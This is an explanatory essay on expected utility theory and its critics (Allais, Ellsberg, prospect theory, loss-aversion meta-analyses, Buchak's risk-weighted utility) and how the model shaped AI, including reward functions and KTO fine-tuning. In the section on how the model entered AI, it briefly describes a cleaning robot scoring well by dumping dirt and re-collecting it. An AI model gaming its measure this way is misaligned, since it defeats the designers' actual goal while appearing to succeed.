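# Bounded rationality, behavioural economics and the expected-utility model of AI decision-making

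## The expected-utility agent and its place in AI

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It describes an agent that has consistent preferences, assigns a probability to everything that might happen, and picks the option with the best outcomes on average, weighting each outcome by its probability. Economists have used this agent as their model of a rational person since the 1940s. AI researchers later adopted it as a model of the machine they hoped to build, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes it as the standard assumption about rational action in the machine learning and AI safety literatures.

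Two bodies of research challenge the expected-utility model. Behavioural economics, which studies how people actually make economic decisions, has found that people depart from the model in predictable ways. Research on bounded rationality examines what good decisions look like for agents with limited information, time and computation, and it suggests that some of those departures may be sensible. How much either finding should concern AI designers depends on exactly what the model assumes.

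### Four axioms and a formula

The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 considered a lottery ticket with equal chances of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, which is 10,000 on average. Bernoulli argued that a rich man does well to buy it for 9,000 and a pauper does not, because each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many. The choice therefore depends on the money's utility, meaning how much it is worth to the person who gets it. Bentham and Mill later took utility to be pleasure or happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that decision theorists today mostly treat it as a measure of preference. This makes utility harder to measure, because a preference only ranks one thing above another, and calculating expected utility requires numbers precise enough to multiply by probabilities.

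John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved the problem in 1944 by looking at preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each. A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, and pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The fruit in the examples below comes from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

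- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Between an apple and a banana, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. Having no view on the matter breaks the axiom.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who would rather take the train than the bus, and the bus than the car, would rather take the train than the car.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B. Suppose someone likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate. Some weighting of a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails must make the toss exactly as attractive as a sure banana. The axiom rules out valuing one thing infinitely more than another.
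- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Take two coins with the same weighting. One pays an apple on heads, the other pays a banana, and both pay chocolate on tails. Whoever prefers apples to bananas must prefer the apple coin, whatever the weighting.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences obey these axioms exactly when there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

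EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes of lottery L and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the first three axioms give every lottery a number, and independence makes that number a probability-weighted average. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, omits independence from his list of the axioms, but without it they do not imply that the agent maximises expected utility.

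The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on expected utility illustrates the formula with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

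The walker should take the umbrella. But that can change if the outcomes keep the same order and only the gaps between their utilities change. If staying dry without carrying the umbrella is worth 8, staying dry but carrying it is worth 4, and getting wet is worth 2, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

The ranking of outcomes is the same in both versions, so the difference must lie in the walker's attitude to gambles, which the continuity axiom shows how to measure. On the original numbers, the utility of carrying the umbrella is halfway between those of the worst and best outcomes, so the walker would swap it for a gamble between getting wet and walking dry without an umbrella only if the chance of staying dry were at least one half. On the revised numbers, a chance of one third would be enough.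 Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 40% chance of staying dry, so the walker would carry it on the original numbers and leave it at home on the revised ones.

### Savage and subjective probability

The example gave no source for the walker's 60%. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with known probabilities, as a roulette wheel does, but the weather does not. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts alone, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world.

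The trick is to look at bets. Offer someone the same prize on two different events. If she would rather win £100 in the event of rain tomorrow than win £100 in the event of a late train, she counts rain as more likely than a late train. Savage proved that when preferences satisfy his axioms, all such comparisons fit one probability function P and no other. The agent then ranks acts by their subjective expected utility (SEU), which is expected utility computed with her own degrees of belief:

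SEU(A) = Σₛ P(s) · u(A(s))

The sum runs over the states s, and A(s) is the outcome of act A in state s. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) calls SEU the most widely shared normative benchmark in decision theory, but does not claim that it is the only correct one.

Savage's result depends on strong assumptions. His agent must have preferences over a vast range of acts, including, for every outcome, an act that produces it in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of total bliss for everyone, which no act could bring about in the states where a meteor has wiped out humanity. Each outcome must also have the same utility in every state. "I have a bathing suit" therefore does not count as an outcome, because a bathing suit is worth more at the beach than at the tennis court. Savage meant the theory for "small worlds", simplified situations whose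 possibilities the agent can survey in advance.

### What a representation theorem proves

Both results are representation theorems, which show that choices obey certain axioms exactly when one can describe them as maximising some utility function. Such theorems are useful as tests because choices that break an axiom fit no utility function of the required kind. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes to check AI models for consistency in this way, without needing to know the right answer to any question.

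The theorems do not show that the agent calculates anything. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* stresses that SEU is a way of assessing choices. A rational person need only act as if she maximised SEU, so a shopper who has never heard of expected utility may satisfy every axiom.

Nor do they show that the utilities and probabilities in the description are really in the agent's head. Philosophers call this claim the Reality Condition, and several, including Lyle Zynda, have disputed it because the same choices always fit other descriptions too. In the umbrella case, a walker who thinks rain 60% likely makes the same choices as one who thinks it 75% likely but cares half as much about whatever happens in the rain, since the ratio of 0.75 × ½ to 0.25 is the same as the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. Savage excludes the second description by assuming that utility does not vary with the state, but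 the choices themselves do not exclude it. A defender can reply that having a belief of 60% consists in choosing this way, but must then explain why that description is better than its rivals.

The theorems also don't show whether the agent's goals are good. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. A perfect maximiser could want to cure a disease, for example, or to spread it.

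Some defenders of the theory appeal to the long run rather than to the axioms. Over many independent repetitions of the same gamble, the average utility will very probably be close to the expected utility of a single play, so an agent that maximises expected utility will probably do well in the long run. This argument works well for casinos but less well for choosing a career or a spouse, which people do a few times at most and under different conditions each time. The case for the theory therefore depends mostly on whether a rational agent must obey the axioms.

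### Descriptive, normative and prescriptive questions

In 1953 Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. Whether such a finding refutes expected utility theory depends on the theory's aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality distinguishes three aims. A descriptive theory explains or predicts the decisions people make. A normative theory sets the standard for evaluating decisions. A prescriptive theory recommends what a particular agent should do, given that standard and the agent's abilities.

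Giuseppe Peano's axioms are the standard for sums of whole numbers. Teachers do not start young children on these axioms, and children's mistakes in addition are not evidence against them. Similarly, expected utility theory wrongly predicts what people will choose in many situations, but this alone does not settle how they should choose. Prospect theory, the best-known account of choice in behavioural economics, competes with expected utility as a description of how people choose, but its founders did not offer it as a rival standard.

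The normative claim still needs a defence, and cases where breaking an axiom seems reasonable on reflection count against it. Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer is such a case. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each a slightly stronger electric shock than the last. He receives $10,000 for every step up and can never go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step seems worth taking. But at the top he is in agony, and he would rather be at 0 without the $10 million. His preferences are not transitive, and it is hard to say which of them is mistaken. An argument about what it is reasonable to want might settle the matter, but a survey of what people do would not.

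Advice on how to make decisions can also differ from the expected-utility standard. Savage noticed that to comply fully with his theory, a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wanted a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking, but suspected that it would lead to paradox. Anyone building a machine with a finite processor routinely has to account for the effort of computation.

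### How the model entered AI

The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook makes rational agents central to the book's approach. It defines a rational agent as one that always selects the action it expects to maximise its performance measure, given everything it has perceived so far and whatever knowledge its designers built in. The performance measure corresponds to utility, and "expects" implies probability. Like the expected-utility model, the definition doesn't specify what the agent's goals should be. A cleaning robot whose performance measure is the amount of dirt it picks up could do very well by dumping the dirt on the floor and picking it up again.

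Other researchers have acknowledged the influence of economics more explicitly. Naudé quotes David Parkes and Michael Wellman, who describe the aim of AI research as building "a synthetic homo economicus", and Marcus Hutter, who holds that every task requiring intelligence amounts to maximising some expected utility. Naudé also counts value, loss and reward functions among the AI equivalents of utility functions. However, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found that the field uses several competing definitions of rationality. They regard perfect rationality, in which every action maximises expected utility, as unrealistic in most environments.

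The closest tie between the model and working systems is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Its actions earn a numerical reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to raise the expected total. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a signal. This is trivially true if a goal just means some fixed behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) observe in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that the designer can then give a reward of +1 for each action that conforms to that behaviour and −1 for any other.

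Bowling and colleagues took a more demanding reading and worked out what it requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is the whole sequence of what the agent observes and does. If those preferences obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a suitable reward always exists: pay the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened since the beginning, and computing it may take a complete memory. Reinforcement learning normally uses a reward that depends on the latest step alone. For that, Bowling and colleagues proved, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Utility then builds up step by step:

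u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is a step, h the history that follows it, r(t) the reward for the step, and γ(t) a discount factor between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, the axiom means that an agent with an even chance of two histories, one wonderful and one dull, must not care which of them comes after a delay.

So a designer who writes down a reward function of this kind has accepted five axioms, perhaps without noticing. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) explain what these axioms rule out. Someone who believes that happiness and justice are incomparable cannot express that belief in a reward function, because completeness forbids it, and independence excludes some goals that are sensitive to risk. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan do not want to abandon reward, but they ask designers to know what they give up by using it.

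Researchers have to test whether a current AI system behaves like an expected-utility agent. Developers train frontier models mainly to predict the next piece of a text, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, although reinforcement learning still plays an important role. The reward function used to train a system may also differ from the goal the system ends up with. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that a theory able to predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance, which suggests that nobody has one.

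### Simon's objection and the assumptions at issue

Herbert Simon thought that the model required too much of any real decision-maker. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he noted that the agent must attach definite pay-offs to every possible outcome, put all the pay-offs in a complete order, and know either what will happen or how probable it is. He saw no evidence that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity. He wanted to replace the "global rationality" of economic man with a kind of rational behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms have in the environments where they live. This is the founding definition of bounded rationality, a phrase he introduced two years later. He offered it as a possible standard for good decisions as well as a description of human ones, and suggested that it might guide the design of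 computers. His best-known alternative to maximising is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough.

Simon's complaint was mainly about computation. The expected-utility agent rests on at least five assumptions, and it is possible to reject any one of them while keeping much of the rest:

- The agent's attitude to risk shows up only in its utilities, and each outcome counts in exact proportion to its probability.
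- The agent has a definite probability for every relevant state of the world.
- Its preference between two options stays the same whatever else is on offer and however someone words the choice.
- It can compare any two options, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- It can work out the best option without limits on time, memory or computation.

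## Risk, losses and the weighting of probabilities

In expected utility theory, an agent's caution comes only from its utilities, and an outcome that is twice as likely counts twice as much. Allais thought sensible people do not treat probabilities this way and designed his pair of choices to prove it.

### The Allais paradox

The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D.

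- A: 100 million francs for certain.
- B: 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89, nothing with probability 0.01.
- C: 100 million with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing.
- D: 500 million with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and then D. A makes them rich for certain, and B might leave them with nothing. In the second choice they will probably get nothing anyway, so they try for the bigger prize. But no utility function fits both choices:

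A over B: u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0)

D over C: 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100)

Savage himself chose A and D when he first met the problem. He then rewrote it as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets (prizes in millions):

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
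| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

On tickets 1 to 11, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. In each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option one takes, so by the independence axiom they should not affect the choice. Savage concluded that he had made a mistake and switched from D to C. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable and the axiom was wrong.

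The share of people who choose as Allais predicted depends heavily on the experiment. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies. The table shows some of those results, from Conlisk (1989), Huck and Müller (2012), and Baillon and colleagues (2016). Careless answers would produce the opposite violation, B and C, about as often as A and D, so a large gap between those two columns suggests a systematic pattern.

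| Experiment | People | Top prize (2010 dollars) | A and D | B and C | Consistent with expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, students | 236 | $8.8 million, hypothetical | 44% | 7% | 50% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 401 | $5.7 million, hypothetical | 34% | 16% | 51% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 524 | $28, real | 19% | 7% | 74% |
| Huck and Müller, students | 74 | $28, real | 7% | 1% | 92% |
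| Baillon and colleagues, students | 155 | $23, real | 3% | 56% | 41% |

Blavatskyy and colleagues call the paradox fragile. Hypothetical prizes raise the share choosing A and D by about 10 percentage points on average. Stating each option as a plain list of probabilities, rather than as frequencies or a lottery in several stages, raises it by about 13. The last row of the table comes from an experiment with a different balance of probabilities. Allais made B from A by moving 0.11 of probability from the middle prize, nearly all of it to the top prize. When experimenters split that probability about evenly between the top prize and nothing, the opposite violation tends to become the more common one. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) found that the results also depend on design in Allais's other problem, where dividing both chances of winning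 by the same number can reverse people's preference.

These results weaken the popular explanation that people are drawn to certainty, but 59% of the people in the last row still violated independence. Professionals also violate it. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) offered 156 money managers bets on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index, with prizes of $25,000 and $75,000, and 53% made the Allais pair of choices.

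### Cumulative prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe such choices, and revised it in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory. The theory changes the expected-utility formula in three places.

The first change is the reference point. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to this point, which is usually what they have now, rather than by the total wealth the outcome leaves them with. The wording of a choice can shift the reference point.

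A value function then takes the place of utility:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent makes each additional dollar gained or lost matter a little less than the one before. The multiplier 2.25, usually written λ, is the coefficient of loss aversion. It means that losing $100 hurts 2.25 times as much as winning $100 pleases.

The last change replaces probabilities with decision weights, using the function

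w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains it turns a probability of 1% into about 0.06, 50% into 0.42 and 99% into 0.91, so people overweight small chances and underweight large ones.

The 1979 theory applied such a function to each probability separately, so when there are many outcomes the weights can add up to much more than 1. In a gamble with ten equally likely prizes of $91, $92 and so on up to $100, each 10% chance gets a weight of 0.186. The weights add up to 1.86, so the gamble would seem better than $100 for certain. The 1992 version avoids this by ranking the outcomes. The weight of a gain is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing better), and losses work the same way from the worst outcome upwards.

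The numbers come from an experiment in which 25 graduate students chose between gambles and sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. They valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at a median of $14, and a 95% chance at $78. They would pay $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, but only $84 to avoid a 95% chance. So they took risks when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoided them when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

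Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the formula with a die. You win the number of dollars shown if it is even and pay that number if it is odd. Filling in their median parameters gives:

| Outcome | −$5 | −$3 | −$1 | $2 | $4 | $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Decision weight | 0.231 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.097 | 0.239 |
| Value | −9.27 | −5.92 | −2.25 | 1.84 | 3.39 | 4.84 |
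| Weight × value | −2.14 | −0.70 | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 1.16 |

The total is about −1.4, so a person with these parameters refuses to play. The player would gain 50 cents on average, and an expected-utility maximiser with $1,000 and logarithmic utility would value the game at 49 cents and accept. Loss aversion accounts for the refusal, since the total would be positive with λ = 1 and everything else unchanged. It turns negative once λ passes about 1.2.

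Probability weighting lets the theory explain the Allais choices. Raising a probability from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009. Yet the 1992 parameters do not predict the Allais choices at Allais's own stakes, because they make 500 million worth about four times as much as 100 million, so B beats A. They do predict them in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version, where the two prizes were 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds. This fits the finding of Blavatskyy and colleagues that this pair of choices is more common when the middle prize is close to the top one.

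### How strong is loss aversion?

Economists still use a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25 in simulations of financial markets, although it is a median from 25 students. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) put the mean of 607 estimates from 150 articles at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. In an earlier version of the paper (2021), they reported that 94% of the estimates were above 1 and that the median was 1.69. They also described two narrower meta-analyses with lower estimates. One, of consumers' brand choices, gave 1.49 or 1.73 depending on the model. The other re-estimated λ from the raw data of 17 articles on gambles and gave 1.31.

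Most of the evidence for an average near 2 comes from students, so it does not show that most people are loss averse. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in all, and played out their choices for money. One question offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. This bet loses money on average, yet 60% of the public accepted it, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists asked to predict the results were nearly right about the students but expected only 30% of the public to accept.

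Across the surveys, about half of Americans were loss tolerant, meaning that they gave losses less weight than equal gains. This was not simply a fondness for gambling, since only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, so it does not look like a mistake that cleverer people avoid. Chapman and colleagues also found that loss-tolerant people were more likely to have gambled recently and held more of their assets in shares, which suggests that the survey measured something real.

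Researchers also disagree about whether experiments create loss aversion. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) lists six experimental features that make it more likely to appear, including high stakes and a safe option presented as the status quo. Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* describes the doubts of David Gal, who ran experiments in which mug owners hesitated to sell and others hesitated to buy. Gal came to suspect that both groups couldn't be bothered to trade.

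The sharpest disagreement is about small sums. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2019) defended loss aversion in studies with stakes of at most €6 and $20, and Zeif and Yechiam (2022) reproduced their result with the original method. But according to *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, the effect vanished for small amounts when five further studies with 2,001 participants presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* controlled for curvature and probability weighting and found coefficients between 1.25 and 1.45 at both small and large stakes. Loss aversion therefore seems to exist, but it is probably far from universal, with a coefficient below 2.25.

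The average finding on probability weighting has held up better, though its cause is less clear. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers. On a scale where 1 means full sensitivity to changes in probability, people averaged 0.68. But the estimates varied with how experimenters asked the questions, which should not happen if the estimates measure a stable preference. Imai and colleagues point to work by Ryan Oprea, who found the same weighting pattern in tasks that were equally complicated but involved no risk. In another experiment, Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider let people see sample draws from gambles whose odds they already knew, and the insensitivity disappeared. If much of probability weighting is confusion about complicated options, AI designers have little reason to copy it.

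### Risk-weighted expected utility

A person might still give extra weight to bad outcomes without being confused. In 1982 John Quiggin proposed rank-dependent utility, which weights ranked outcomes as cumulative prospect theory does but has no reference point and no separate treatment of losses. The philosopher Lara Buchak built a normative theory on the same idea in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Number the outcomes from worst to best. The risk-weighted expected utility of a gamble is then

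REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since it is sure to get at least that much. It then adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the agent's own degree of belief that it will do at least that well. The function r rises from 0 to 1 and represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, and an even chance of gaining 1 unit of utility is worth only a quarter of a unit.

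This cautious agent can make Allais's choices. Suppose winning nothing is worth 0, winning 100 million is worth 1 and winning 500 million is worth 2. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so the agent chooses A. C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so the agent chooses D.

Buchak's argument that such an agent is rational starts from the idea that rationality consists in choosing good means to one's ends. Utilities describe how much the agent wants each end, and probabilities describe how likely each act is to achieve it. Neither determines how much of a guaranteed minimum to give up for a chance at something excellent, and Buchak thinks agents can rationally differ on this. Suppose someone wants a stamp and a pair of gloves, and having one does not change how much she wants the other. She can choose between a coin toss that gives her one or the other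 and a coin toss that gives her both or neither. Expected utility theory requires her to be indifferent, but it seems sensible to prefer the toss that guarantees her something.

Defenders of expected utility often answer that the outcomes need a fuller description. They argue that ending up with nothing is worse after turning down a certain fortune, because of the disappointment. If that counts as a separate outcome, choosing A and D no longer violates independence. This works for people who would feel the disappointment, but not for someone who simply values the guarantee. And if theorists may redescribe outcomes without limit, the axiom no longer rules out any pattern of choices.

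A more serious objection is that the cautious agent can abandon its own plans. Suppose it holds one of Savage's 100 tickets, and an official first announces whether the ticket is among numbers 12 to 100, which pay 100 million. If it is not, the agent may take either a sure 100 million or a 10/11 chance of 500 million. Beforehand, planning to take the sure money amounts to choosing A and planning to gamble amounts to choosing B, so the agent plans to take the sure money. But if the official announces that the ticket is one of the first eleven, the sure money is worth 1 and the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. The agent now wants to gamble, although its tastes have not changed and it foresaw this announcement as a possibility.

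An agent that foresees the change would pay a little to give up the later choice. It would also rather commit itself before the announcement than hear it first, even though the information is free. An expected-utility maximiser never needs to do either, because the branches that did not happen cancel out of its calculation. In 1988 Peter Hammond developed this reasoning into a formal argument that consistent choice over time requires independence.

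Edward McClennen replied that a rational agent can be resolute and carry out the plan it judged best at the start. Buchak accepts that her agents will sometimes refuse free evidence, and defends the refusal by arguing that evidence can mislead and that looking at it is a risk. The underlying disagreement is whether an agent in the middle of a plan may care about outcomes that were possible earlier but no longer are. If so, the cautious agent can keep to its plan and avoid these losses. Otherwise, Buchak's agents must sometimes give something up to restrain themselves.

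### Prospect theory in machine learning

The same difficulty appears when engineers train a reinforcement learning agent on a prospect-theory objective. Standard algorithms calculate the value of a situation from the next reward and the average value of the situations that might follow. This method does not work with probability weighting, because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among all possible outcomes of the whole run.

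In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Prashanth L. A., Cheng Jie and colleagues treated each complete run as a single gamble. Their algorithm simulates many runs, sorts the total returns and applies the decision weights to the sorted list. It then makes small random changes to all the agent's parameters, compares the scores and adjusts the parameters in the direction that scored better. The researchers proved that the procedure converges and used it to control traffic lights in a simulation. In 2024 Olivier Lepel and Anas Barakat derived a more direct way to calculate how to improve the parameters, which worked better on larger problems.

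Here the theory models the people affected, since a driver may resent an unusually long wait more than she enjoys an equally unusual short one. That is a reasonable aim, but the right value of λ for real drivers is an open question when about half of Americans are loss tolerant. The trained controller also avoids the problem of abandoned plans as long as it follows the policy it learned. A system that recalculated its objective halfway through a run could abandon its plan, as Buchak's agent does.

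Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which *KTO* (2024) introduced, borrows from the theory more loosely. Developers often adjust a language model with people's judgements of its answers. The popular method Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. KTO needs only single answers marked desirable or undesirable. For a prompt x and an answer y it defines an implicit reward,

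r(x, y) = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer and π_ref is the probability that the original model gave it. The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The value of the answer is then

v = λ_D σ(β(r − z)) if it is desirable, and v = λ_U σ(β(z − r)) if it is undesirable

Here σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, β sets its steepness, and z is the reference point, an average measure of how far the model has drifted from the original. Training raises v, which makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

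KTO takes three features from prospect theory, namely the reference point, a value curve that flattens in both directions, and the option of weighting bad answers more heavily than good ones. It leaves out probability weighting. The developer chooses the weights on good and bad answers, λ_D and λ_U, and they don't measure anyone's loss aversion. Nothing in the procedure makes the model itself averse to losses when it chooses between gambles.

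In *KTO*'s experiments, the method did as well as or better than methods that use pairs, despite its simpler data. The paper suggests that successful training objectives work partly because they reflect human biases. The results support this only weakly, because the flat ends of the curve also reduce the influence of answers far from the reference point, which could help with mislabelled data whether or not people think that way. *KTO* concludes that no single objective is best for every setting.

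Other researchers have since applied the method elsewhere. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapts it to image generators and cites its resilience to noisy preference data. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual, citing its ability to handle unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

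## Choice when probabilities are unknown

Allais's gambles come with stated probabilities. When none are given, subjective expected utility (SEU) requires the agent to choose as if it had assigned its own. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes some simple bets on which many sensible people violate this requirement.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball at random, and each bet pays as follows.

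| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II: on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. The first preference implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and so that black is more likely than red. No probability distribution fits both preferences. Prospect theory's weighting function cannot explain them either, because it always gives the more likely event the greater weight.

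Yellow pays the same under both bets in each pair, so it should not affect the choice between them, according to the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of the independence axiom. But it does affect what people know about their chance of winning, which is exactly 1/3 with bet I and 2/3 with bet IV but depends on the unknown mixture with bets II and III. Ellsberg used the term "ambiguity" for this quality of the information about II and III.

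Ellsberg informally asked colleagues how they would choose between such bets, then let them reconsider in light of Savage's axioms. Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Savage had revised his own choices in Allais's problem to fit them, but he violated them here and stood by his choices. Later experiments have had more mixed results. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve varied the number of red balls to find when people became indifferent between bets with known and unknown probabilities. Treating the unknown colours as equally likely predicted people's choices better than any rival rule, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect.

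### Three rules for the four bets

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that allows Ellsberg's choices. The agent has a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each act by its worst expected utility over the set:

V(A) = min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) · u(A(s))

This is maxmin expected utility. In the urn, red has probability 1/3, black has some probability q between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the rest. The prize is worth 100 units of utility and losing is worth 0. The table gives each bet's maxmin value and its score under two other rules.

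| Bet | Chance of winning | Maxmin value | Smooth value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/3 | 33.3 | 5.77 | 100 |
| II | q | 0 | 4.08 | 100 |
| III | 1 − q | 33.3 | 7.89 | 100 |
| IV | 2/3 | 66.7 | 8.16 | 100 |

The maxmin agent chooses I and IV, as Ellsberg's subjects did. It evaluates bet II as if there were no black balls, and bet III as if there were no yellow ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms require independence only for mixtures with a sure outcome, and add a preference for hedging. For example, if you toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow, you win with probability 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow balls, although the maxmin rule values each bet alone at zero.

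Valuing the bet on black at zero seems too pessimistic, since a bet that cannot win has the same value. A smaller set of probabilities gives a less extreme result. If the agent is confident that q lies between 0.2 and 0.5, bet II is worth 20 and bet III 50, and it still chooses I and IV. This is closer to Ellsberg's view that people treat bad outcomes as somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. But the rule does not determine how large the set should be.

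In the smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, the agent also considers the other possibilities. It gives a probability to each distribution, calculates the bet's expected utility under each, applies a curve φ to the results and averages them. The table uses a square root for φ and assumes the 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. Bet II then scores ½√0 + ½√66.7 = 4.08. If φ is a straight line, the model reduces to SEU, and the more sharply φ bends, the closer the agent comes to maxmin. However, the agent needs probabilities over probabilities, which may be as hard to justify as the ones it lacked.

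Minimax regret, a rule that Savage discussed, compares each payoff with the best one available in the same state and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Bet I falls short by 100 if the ball is black, and bet II by 100 if it is red. The same is true of III and IV, so the rule ranks the two bets in each pair equally and does not explain the choices. Ellsberg also noted that the rule violates Savage's ordering axiom, since an option's regret depends on what else is available.

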